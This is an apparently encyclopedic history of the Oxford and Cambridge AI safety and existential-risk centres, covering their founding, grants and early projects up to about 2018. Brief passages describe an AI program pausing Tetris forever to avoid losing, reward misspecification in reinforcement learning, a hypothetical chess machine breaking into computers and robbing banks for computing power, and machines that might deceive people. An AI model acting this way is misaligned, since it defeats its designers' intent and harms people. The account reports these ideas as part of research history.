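# Academic centres for AI safety and long-term AI, founded or enlarged 2015–2017

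## The first existential-risk centres at Oxford and Cambridge, 2005–2014

Four university centres made the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) a subject of paid academic research. The oldest, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), opened at the University of Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at the University of Cambridge in 2012. Both grew after 2015, when donors and foundations began to give large sums to AI safety. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), led from Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, both opened in 2016. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024.

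### What the centres study

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or survive but permanently lose its long-term potential, for instance through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Commonly cited examples are nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced AI.

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. This is difficult because programmers have to give the system a goal, and the goal they write down may leave out something they took for granted. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII built a program that taught itself to play Nintendo games. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* retells how the program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game and leaving it paused. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, can go wrong in the same way. The system tries out actions, receives a numerical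 reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody has to show it how to do the task, but it learns whatever earns the most reward, which may not be the task if its designers chose the rewards poorly.

AI governance is the study of the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, explains why FHI took it up alongside the technical work: even if researchers solved AI safety on paper, getting developers to build and deploy safe systems would be a separate set of problems. (Sandberg worked at FHI almost from the start, and warns readers that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.)

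### How a university research centre works

A centre of this kind belongs to a university department, its host faculty, which employs the staff and has to approve appointments and grants. FHI's host was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with which it later fell out. Few of the researchers have permanent posts, and most work on fixed-term contracts that usually last as long as the grant that pays for them. In 2012, a programme under FHI's director advertised for someone to study the social effects of new technology. The advertisement, *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, offered one year full-time or two years part-time, at £29,249 to £39,257 a year.

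A project grant pays for one named piece of work. In philosophy, it typically covers the researchers' salaries, perhaps a workshop, and minimal administration. A centre can spend unrestricted funding on any of its work, and much of the value of this money lies in covering gaps in grant funding. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that later became FHI's main funder, noted that with enough unrestricted money in reserve, the institute could offer someone a job without waiting for a grant decision and promise a current researcher a salary between grants.

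*Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports, citing the institute's staff, that in 2012 FHI had no grant to cover Sandberg or his colleague Stuart Armstrong and used up its reserve of "non-assigned" funds to keep them on. In the discussion below that post, one of the institute's researchers said more money would let it hire more people, offer longer contracts, and spend less time writing applications or "slavishly following" the terms of existing grants.

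### A three-year project at Oxford

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, provided the money for FHI. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The gift set up what became the Oxford Martin School, which pays for research that crosses departmental lines. A small part, enough to fund a few people for three years, went to FHI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed to the university's development office.

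The institute would probably not have started without a donor of this sort. The Oxford Martin School's founding director wrote in its *Ideas into Action* that funding councils had long struggled to support interdisciplinary work, and that the School acted as a "kickstarter" for it. According to Sandberg, academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious disciplinary home, and FHI had none of these at the beginning.

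AI was a small part of the original plan for the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom's first web page for the institute listed four programmes: global catastrophic risks, ways of maximising human potential, the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. The page mentioned AI once, in a question that also covered molecular manufacturing. The institute's first big project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding, dealt with the ethics of enhancing human cognition.

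For some years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. He tried to shield them from the ordinary demands of academic life, and they did not have to teach, but they did have to publish in a form that other academics would recognise. Sandberg recalls a strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", sometimes on less relevant topics, just to pay the bills and fit in. The pressure also affected hiring, because faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels and wanted candidates whose work they could follow. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, a large output for such a small group. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been done to satisfy grants, and that this raised worries about a lack of focus.

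FHI's work on catastrophe probably lasted best. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays on threats from asteroids to nuclear war. The conference brought together people who had been working on these threats separately, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines for years.

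Sandberg gives the institute's main income before the larger grants of 2015 and after as follows.

| Funder | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, supplementing that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
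| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

He puts the funding shares for 2005 to 2016 at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These exclude the European enhancement project and the first AI safety grants of 2015, so they describe only the institute's base funding. That funding came to a little over £4 million in eleven years, or less than £400,000 a year.

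Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, and Amlin funded FHI to study whether a flaw in a shared model could bring many of them down together, much as shared errors had spread through the banks in 2007–2008. FHI worked on the question for several years and in 2015 produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg calls the subject useful but "not a natural fit". However, Amlin's money paid for an office administrator and a project manager at a time when Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had been doing the fundraising, the press work, the conferences and most of the management by himself. By then the staff had grown to 13, from four or five in 2011.

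### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. He found the problem of self-improving machines much deeper than he had expected, and the chapter on AI grew until it displaced the rest of the book. Around the same time, FHI's work on human enhancement was winding down. Its researchers had published a good deal on the subject and had come to think it would matter less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes.

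The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in Oxford in January 2011. Bostrom's draft circulated among the participants, and one of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported a poll of participants on when machines would be able to substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. Many respondents put a lot of weight on both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" consequences. Only 35 people replied, about 41% of those present, and people who attend such a conference are not a random sample. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with great caution. The participants were not wildly optimistic about AI, however. A month before IBM's Watson computer beat the human champions of the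 quiz show *Jeopardy!*, their median estimate of its chance of winning was 64.5%.

Also in 2011, the Martin School gave Bostrom a second programme, on the impacts of future technology. *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, a notice on the forum LessWrong, described it as roughly a spin-off of FHI with a focus on AI and nanotechnology. FHI hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. These were odd appointments for a philosophy faculty, and AI safety was not yet much of a field.

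The institute tried to create one by holding more conferences. In December 2012 it ran a meeting on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It held the meeting jointly with the annual conference of researchers trying to build such systems, and most of that conference's roughly 150 participants stayed for it. In his editorial to the published papers, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller (2014) reports that the organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions after anonymous review. Invited speaker Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine whose only goal was to win at chess could become dangerous. More computing power would help it win, and money would buy computing power, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

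Müller had organised the academic side of the meeting with Bostrom, but he had doubts about the whole enterprise. Arguments like Omohundro's depend on a superintelligence being an agent with goals, rather like a person, and Müller thought it might have no goals at all. He also asked whether rigorous work was possible on something about which people knew so little, and feared that the results might look more like "theological speculation" than science. He still thought the stakes justified the research. A 3% chance of a crash is enough to make anyone get off a plane, and he thought a similar chance of human extinction was reason enough to study the risk. That is a fair reply to people who think the danger improbable, but it does less to answer the worry about method, since high stakes do not make a question easier to study. On that point, Müller argued only that cautious progress was better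 than none.

In September 2013 FHI hosted another conference, on the philosophy and theory of AI. The keynote speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who would launch CHAI three years later.

Bostrom published his book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, in 2014. Its central worry goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until machines far surpassed people. Bostrom worried that such a machine would pursue whatever goal it had, and would protect human welfare only so far as the goal included it. In his best-known example, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible might use the atoms in human bodies as raw material. This could happen without any malice, and even if the person who set the goal wanted nothing unusual.

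Bostrom's book drew on a good deal of shared work. FHI's study group discussed the drafts and wrote papers that grew out of this work. According to a comment under *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, researchers from the Singularity Institute, the US non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy with their Oxford colleagues, and much of the result was going into Bostrom's manuscript.

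The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* credits *Superintelligence* with helping to shift the global view of AI. The School funded the programme, so it had an interest in saying so. But the book was a bestseller, Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk later gave $10 million for research on AI risk, which funded the 2015 grants.

### Cambridge announces a centre

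The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in the summer of 2011. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Huw Price (2013) describes sharing the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. Tallinn told him he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price, a philosopher, was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. He already knew Martin Rees, a cosmologist there and former president of the Royal Society who had been warning about biotechnology for years, and he introduced Rees to Tallinn.

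In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three were proposing a new centre, which did not yet have premises or long-term funding. Price conceded that the risks could sound like science fiction, and argued that this added to the danger because it might keep them outside "serious" investigation. He said openly that Cambridge could lend them academic respectability. Some of the press reported that the university would study robots taking over the world.

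The founders defined existential risks more narrowly than FHI did, as roughly those that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. They excluded asteroids and volcanoes, reasoning that scientists had already studied them fairly well and that they were probably the smaller danger. The three men disagreed about AI. Price wrote that he had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi, though he saw no good grounds for confidence either. AI was Tallinn's main concern, and years later he told Popular Science that the centre's other subjects, such as climate change and nuclear war, were "gateway drugs" that might draw people in.

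Tallinn also provided CSER's first funding, a gift of close to $200,000. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) hosted CSER and gave it logistical support. Tallinn's gift paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time for fundraising. Part of it paid FHI for some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's working hours, and FHI used that money to hire part-time help in his place. He became CSER's acting manager in 2013 while keeping his job at Oxford, and Sandberg remembers that he could work on the bus between the two cities.

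In January 2013 FHI and CSER applied together to the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of academic research, for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The grant would have paid for CSER's first research programme, planned to last five years, and supported joint work with FHI. Price, Rees and Bostrom led the bid with the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, an authority on ethics between generations. The bid passed the first two rounds but not the last. CSER had expected to hire a full research team in the spring of 2014 if it succeeded.

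The European bid by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) failed. Reviewers ranked the proposal highly, but the council left it out in the final round, according to the *CSER funding update* sent to supporters. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn ended the same way. The applicants had always thought the European bid a long shot, because they were asking for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional discipline. FHI had met much the same obstacle in 2005, and CSER got round it as FHI had, through individuals. Two more donors, Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York, agreed to pay for another year of workshops, lectures and grant-writing. CSER was still looking for a grant to pay for its research when Price, Rees and Tallinn gave its first public lecture, *Existential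 Risk*, on 26 February 2014.

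## New grants enlarge the Oxford and Cambridge centres, 2015–2017

CSER had no money for research in early 2014, and FHI had operated on less than £400,000 a year. Both won large grants in the second half of 2015. The first of these grants came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston that Tallinn had helped to found in 2014.

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and issued an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, calling for research on how to keep the technology "robust and beneficial". Musk responded with his $10 million, and FLI invited academics to apply for a first round of grants worth about $6 million. Applicants could request funding for a small project or a research centre.

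Nearly 300 applied. Open Philanthropy had recently made AI risk one of its priorities, and it followed the competition closely, with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. It concluded that $6 million would not cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000. Musk's terms were a further reason. As Open Philanthropy explains, his money had to go out in equal parts over three years, so FLI could hardly have spent it all if it backed any project that lasted only one or two. The extra money made room for shorter projects. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. (A later page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.)

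Open Philanthropy knew of no call for proposals before FLI's that aimed to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It was pleased with the winners but had some complaints about the process. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants wondered whether such small grants were worth applying for. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why so few of the winners worked on deep learning, the neural-network method behind most recent progress in AI.

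### The joint centre for AI strategy

The largest award in the round, $1.5 million (about £1 million), went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy. It was the only award for a research centre. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), one of a series of profiles of FLI's grant holders, reproduces the proposal. The applicants argued that governments had often made policy for powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after putting them to use. They thought this would be too late for machines that surpassed people in most fields, because safety measures might take decades to put in place. The centre would therefore draft and test policies for governments and companies before anyone could build such a machine.

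The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) the largest institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. The field was small enough that this did not require many people. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* put the institute at around 24 people at the end of that year, including support staff and associates.

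Sandberg says that FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from this round, which is more than the centre grant because two of them also won project grants. Owain Evans won $227,212 for work on inferring what people want from their choices, even when they choose impulsively or plan badly (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). Owen Cotton-Barratt won $119,670 for a model of how to divide AI safety work between near and distant problems (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*). The three grants add up to $1,846,882, so Sandberg's total credits the whole centre grant to Oxford, although CSER shared it.

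FHI called the new body the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, and most of its early work seems to have come from Oxford. Kumar lists three papers. Bostrom wrote about the consequences of AI developers publishing their work openly, and the philosopher Toby Ord drafted a paper on lessons for AI from the development of the atomic bomb. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and FHI's Armstrong wrote the third, a technical paper on machines that people can safely interrupt. FHI's people also worked on seven of the eight projects that Kumar describes as under way. The eighth was Cambridge's effort to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The two universities held workshops together, including a four-day one in 2016 on policies for responsible AI development, and planned a meeting on malicious uses of AI for February 2017.

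The centre's main legacy was a research programme at FHI. In 2016 the institute hired Miles Brundage as the centre's policy research fellow. Carrick Flynn, another staff member, set up a group on the global politics of AI with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. By the end of the year the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Dafoe moved to FHI in 2017 to found its Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which eventually became the institute's largest team.

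The programme was slower to produce the policies promised in the proposal. In 2015 the applicants had spoken of formulating, analysing and testing regulation, but in 2018 one of the programme's researchers, Jade Leung, told FLI that the team did not yet have robust and concrete recommendations for the near term because too much about the problem was uncertain. Much of the team's work was still to figure out which questions to ask, which was probably a sensible use of the money in a field with so few people.

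### Research money from Brussels and from Templeton

The European Research Council had turned down FHI and CSER's joint bid, but in August 2015 it awarded Bostrom a €2 million Advanced Grant, which is for established researchers. His project, UnPrEDICT, dealt with the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back from a technology that might prove disastrous until scientists understand it better. This was a narrower subject than a "science of existential risk".

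Bostrom objected that finding out more can be dangerous too, as reported in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). An experiment to test whether geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, is safe might itself do great damage. So might gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a virus new abilities to study it. Bostrom added that many such decisions depend less on missing scientific knowledge than on moral questions, such as what people owe to future generations.

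According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the team planned to start with moral uncertainty, using voting theory to give rival moral views a say in decisions, roughly as voters have one. It would then add methods for dealing with ignorance of the facts and test the result on three case studies: geoengineering, biotechnology with both beneficial and harmful uses, and automation and machine intelligence. The project lasted well beyond the first wave of AI safety funding. Its final reporting period ran to March 2021, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*.

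CSER's first big research grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which the investor John Templeton had endowed. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records $2,744,668 for three years from October 2015, about fourteen times Tallinn's founding gift, with Price as director. Price's team planned to start with a rough model of what studying and managing such risks required, put parts of it into practice, and revise it based on what worked. The project's hypothesis, according to CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, was that researchers who studied these risks together, in one centre with close links to technologists and policymakers, would find things they would otherwise miss.

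Three years' work probably could not have tested that hypothesis, since nobody could run the same research without the centre. The project allowed a wide range of subjects. Its publications include a review of methods that have been used to quantify existential risks, a survey of coming developments in biological engineering, and a philosophical paper on whether someone who is still deciding what to do can sensibly assign a probability to doing it. Templeton later backed a successor project, and Templeton World Charity Foundation describes the first as a pilot.

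This money finally allowed CSER to employ researchers. CSER told its supporters that it had one in September 2015 and eight by August 2016 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2016). The new researchers worked on biotechnology, disaster law, population ethics, the culture of science, how to spot new threats early, and how to classify global catastrophes. Only one, Yang Liu, worked mainly on AI, studying decision theory for advanced systems. CSER expected CFI to take on much of the AI work, and CFI was about to advertise five research posts in Cambridge.

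Most of the new grants did not allow CSER to hire administrators or fundraisers, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, by now its executive director, thought it was "heavily constrained" in those roles compared with similar organisations. He also acknowledged that the first grants leaned towards philosophy and social science, partly because of who CSER's leaders were, and he wanted later ones to pay for more scientists and technologists. Without further grants, the centre's funding would end in September 2018, so he planned to spend the next two years looking for longer-lasting funding instead of expanding.

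### Open Philanthropy and FHI

FHI was in a similar position, but it found a funder willing to give it unrestricted money. It kept applying for academic grants, partly to avoid depending on a single source, and won a share of the Leverhulme Trust's grant for CFI. A private donor, Luke Ding, offered to pay the philosopher William MacAskill's salary for five years, and that of another philosopher, Hilary Greaves, for four years if no one else would. MacAskill and Greaves were working to set up an Oxford institute on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and time. In all, FHI raised £1.4 million in new pledges in 2016.

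Open Philanthropy made its own first grant to FHI in September 2016, giving $115,652 towards hiring Piers Millett, who had helped to run the United Nations office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 2017 it gave FHI £1,620,452 in general support.

FHI then took in and spent about £1 million a year. Most of its income came from academic grants, which come irregularly. It planned to put £1 million of the new money into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million, or from about four months of spending to sixteen. The remaining £620,000 or so would pay for new junior staff.

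Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) page explains the reasons for the grant. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, regarded *Superintelligence* as FHI's most important work and the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. He also valued the other researchers' breadth and philosophical sophistication, and FHI's work with Google DeepMind on technical safety problems. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic side of AI risk, and FHI could use the money immediately.

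Open Philanthropy had substantial reservations. FHI's junior researchers seemed to get little attention from senior staff, and Open Philanthropy suspected that more guidance would help them choose better projects or carry them out better. It also believed that Bostrom was responsible for a large part of FHI's most influential work. Because his own post was already funded and he gave junior colleagues fairly little guidance, doubling FHI's budget might add much less than double the value. Open Philanthropy did not think he was necessarily wrong to spend his time this way. It also worried that FHI had little experience of policy work, and that its limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology could damage its credibility or lead it to miss important points.

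Open Philanthropy thought FHI supervised junior researchers too lightly, yet the part of the grant that did not go into reserves was for more junior researchers. The argument for the reserves was stronger, since a buffer against irregular grants would help FHI whoever was supervising. On expertise, Open Philanthropy pointed to Millett and to recent recruits with a background in machine learning.

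### The £13.3 million award

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy made an award about eight times as large for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy, FHI's word for the study of what matters most to humanity's long-term future. The largest portions were for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt, which gave young researchers two years at the institute, for biosecurity researchers and for GovAI. Much of the money was now for teams led by people other than Bostrom, which Open Philanthropy may or may not have intended as an answer to its earlier doubts.

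Sandberg gives the award as £13.3 million, as does the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (October 2018). Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* page gives "up to £13,428,434". The two figures describe the same award at different dates. An older version of the page, last updated in September 2019 by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, gives £13,328,434. Open Philanthropy updated its own page again in December 2020 and January 2021, and the ceiling rose by £100,000.

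Both figures are maximums. Open Philanthropy promised £6 million at the outset and made the rest conditional on hiring. By January 2021 it had committed $12,250,810. At the exchange rates of those years, the full £13.4 million was worth at least $17 million, so roughly $5 million remained uncommitted.

Even so, the ceiling was about three times FHI's total base funding for 2005 to 2016. The main grants to the two centres in these years were as follows.

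| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | FHI and CSER | FLI | $1,500,000 | Joint centre for AI strategy |
| July 2015 | FHI (Evans) | FLI | $227,212 | Inferring human preferences |
| July 2015 | FHI (Cotton-Barratt) | FLI | $119,670 | Setting priorities in AI safety |
| August 2015 | FHI | European Research Council | €2 million | Alternatives to the precautionary principle |
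| October 2015 | CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | Managing extreme technological risk |
| September 2016 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | $115,652 | Biosecurity |
| March 2017 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | £1,620,452 | Reserves and junior staff |
| July 2018 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13,428,434 | AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training |

Open Philanthropy later made further grants, and its listed awards to FHI total about $20.4 million. The 2018 award makes up three fifths of that.

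The staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew with its funding. It had about 24 people in 2016, a third more than the year before, which implies about 18 in 2015. In the spring of 2017 it secured 50% more office space, according to its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017). Sandberg puts the peak at around 40 people, shortly before the pandemic, when they were fitting desks into every possible corner. His count leaves out interns, summer fellows and visitors, while the 2016 figure includes associates, so the growth may have been somewhat greater than a comparison of the two figures implies. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) stayed smaller and later reported a full-time team of fourteen.

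Sandberg says that a large part of the 2018 award remained unspent, but he does not say how much. More than half of the original sum depended on recruitment, and FHI could recruit only through the Faculty of Philosophy. He blames the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, and then the freeze it imposed in 2020. He is giving the institute's side of a quarrel, but the terms of the award confirm that FHI could not collect the rest of the money if it could not hire.

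## Cambridge founds the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2015–2017

CSER had only just begun to hire researchers when a second Cambridge centre won a much larger grant. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, awarded the university £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). That was about $15 million, one and a half times Musk's gift for AI safety research. CSER and its host, CRASSH, developed the proposal, but CFI was to be a "stand-alone centre" that collaborated closely with CSER, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

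### The Leverhulme Trust's competition

The Trust's money came from William Lever, Lord Leverhulme, who made a fortune in soap and left part of it to support research and education. It had no special interest in AI. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) reported awards of £110 million for 2015, which paid for everything from physics to bursaries for young performers. It has a reputation for backing curiosity-driven research that crosses disciplines and is "perhaps somewhat higher risk" (Leverhulme Trust, *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015*, 2015).

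In December 2014 the Trust invited British universities to compete for funding for new research centres, with up to £10 million for each over ten years. It asked for bold, "disruptive" thinking that would transform understanding of a topic important to society, and it expected applicants to draw on several disciplines, perhaps in new combinations. This suited CSER, whose subject had no traditional discipline.

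Each university could make only one bid as the lead applicant. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a research officer at one university, describes how ten groups there wanted to make the bid and a panel had to choose between very different proposals. When one academic asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, the officer telephoned the Trust. Its staff seemed surprised by the question and said the phrase meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work. The centre also had to be realistic and have no equivalent anywhere in the world.

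Cambridge used its one bid to propose a centre on the future of AI. The Leverhulme Trust chose four centres, and the other three were for forensic science at Dundee, the design of new materials at Liverpool, and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. In Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, the Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, calls the four centres an investment in "discovery-led research" at a time when money for scholarship was short. The Trust expected CFI to develop a new research field on the long-term impacts of AI, and could back it as a promising subject without sharing Tallinn's fears.

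### Ten years of funding

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, had worked on the proposal and thought the grant's length was one of its best features. He wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015) that it was a big step towards making this a field in which the most talented people could expect lasting careers.

In 2015, few researchers could expect long-term funding. CSER's research grant from Templeton lasted three years. The Leverhulme Trust's early-career fellowships also lasted three years and covered only half the salary, and in one round about 750 people applied for 100 of them. Someone who specialised in the long-term effects of AI faced this competition and might also find no jobs left in the field when their first contract ended. A centre with ten years of funding gave them somewhere to apply after that.

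The grant did not make individual jobs permanent, however. CFI planned its opening work as a three-year phase, and one of its early research fellows, the philosopher Karina Vold, held her post from 2017 to 2020, according to Leverhulme CFI's *Completed Projects*. The grant averaged £1 million a year, about what FHI alone was spending, and four universities shared it. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to pay for about ten postdoctoral posts. He was looking for matching money to create more, and hoped to add longer-lasting funding.

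### Four universities

Huw Price, the philosopher who had co-founded CSER, became CFI's academic director. His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning. The centre also had "spokes" at three other universities, led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Shanahan was a roboticist who had spent the previous ten years writing computer models of networks in the brain. He had also advised on the script of *Ex Machina*, a film about a humanlike robot.

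The founders' first priority was to hire an executive director, and they chose Stephen Cave. Cambridge reported his appointment in July 2016 under the headline *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration*. Cave had a doctorate in philosophy from Cambridge and then spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, according to the University of Cambridge's *Stephen Cave*. This experience was useful for coordinating four universities and talking to governments. Most of the research posts were not due to start until spring 2017.

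Cambridge and Oxford announced the grant without saying how the partners would divide it. The money seems to have reached them mainly through shared projects. Price explains in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that each project had an academic leader, most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, and most involved more than one institution or had other outside partners. For example, a project on kinds of intelligence eventually had two postdoctoral researchers at Cambridge and one at Imperial, with Shanahan and the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik among its senior members. The University of Cambridge lists Templeton as a second funder of that project.

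The partners wanted different things from the centre. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the money would let FHI expand its research and strengthen its links abroad. Shanahan told Nancy Mendoza, of Imperial's press office, that he could now divide his time more evenly between building AI and thinking about its possible side effects. Because he wrote code himself, he also hoped to translate between the centre's engineers and its philosophers.

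### The opening projects

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with a speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing" ever to happen to humanity. The centre began with seven projects, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists six, leaving out one on trust and transparency.

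The project closest to FHI's existing work concerned value alignment, Russell's name for the alignment problem. Teams at Oxford and Berkeley led it. Leverhulme CFI's *Value Alignment Problem* mentions, among other ideas, a reinforcement learning system that incurs a penalty to see its rewards. Such a system usually sees its reward after every action without penalty. But if the reward is a person's judgement, somebody has to spend time giving it, so the system needs to learn when a judgement is worth asking for.

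Trust and transparency, under the Cambridge researcher Adrian Weller, dealt with systems already in use. University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency* sets out its three questions:

- How can people find out why a system made a decision, when it has learned to do the task without following steps that a person could read?
- How can they be sure it will work in conditions unlike those it trained on? One possibility was for the system to notice that its surroundings had changed, raise an alert and switch to a safer mode.
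- Would machines be better partners if they could infer what people believe and want? The same ability might help them to deceive and manipulate.

Shanahan gave Mendoza an example of the second problem. A program that had learned to tell jaguars from leopards and cheetahs identified a sofa with a jaguar-print cover as a jaguar.

Researchers on the kinds of intelligence project studied how the abilities of machines, humans and other animals compare, and hoped eventually to map the whole range of possible minds. Cave thought this was necessary because people tend to treat "intelligent" as meaning "like a human". In an interview with Nesta's Harry Armstrong (2017), in *AI*, he pointed out that the first pocket calculator was far better at arithmetic than a person and did not make the occasional mistake. A machine can be very good at one thing and very bad at another, in a pattern that no human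 shares. The researchers expected a better map to improve predictions of when artificial general intelligence might arrive and what its benefits and risks would be.

Leverhulme CFI's *Agents and Persons* describes a more philosophical project with four parts. The first compared machines with other nonhuman agents, such as companies and nations. The second examined whether AI systems would always be tools or whether some might become persons with interests and rights. This matters in practice because tools might be easier to control, while a machine with moral sense might look after people better. The third part studied how capable machines would affect people's sense of being persons, beginning with the future of work. The last examined whether an AI that could rewrite its own software would keep its original goals. If it would not, a solution to the alignment problem might work at first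 and then fail.

The project on science and value examined the value judgements built into the study of intelligence. Such judgements can do good if they direct research towards justice or welfare, but they can do harm when they go unnoticed in a theory and gain the authority of science, for instance by making the poor treatment of some group look normal. According to Leverhulme CFI's *Science, Value, and the Future of Intelligence*, the researchers wanted to determine what scientists of intelligence should study, which methods they should use, and how they should explain the dangers and promise of their work to the public.

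Two projects were about policy. Researchers on the responsible innovation project started from the open letter that FLI had issued at Puerto Rico and asked whether AI companies could develop a culture of safety. Similar efforts in other technologies had produced mixed results, as Leverhulme CFI's *Policy and Responsible Innovation* acknowledges, so the researchers planned to look to them for lessons. They also asked how company leaders could attend to distant problems while they had products to sell.

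The other policy project was on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision. It aimed to bring people concerned about military AI together with experts on international law and the history of arms control. It also raised the wider question of how far anyone should delegate an irreversible decision to a machine. Legal systems have long had rules for delegating decisions, but only to other people or to institutions made up of people.

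### Present and distant problems in one centre

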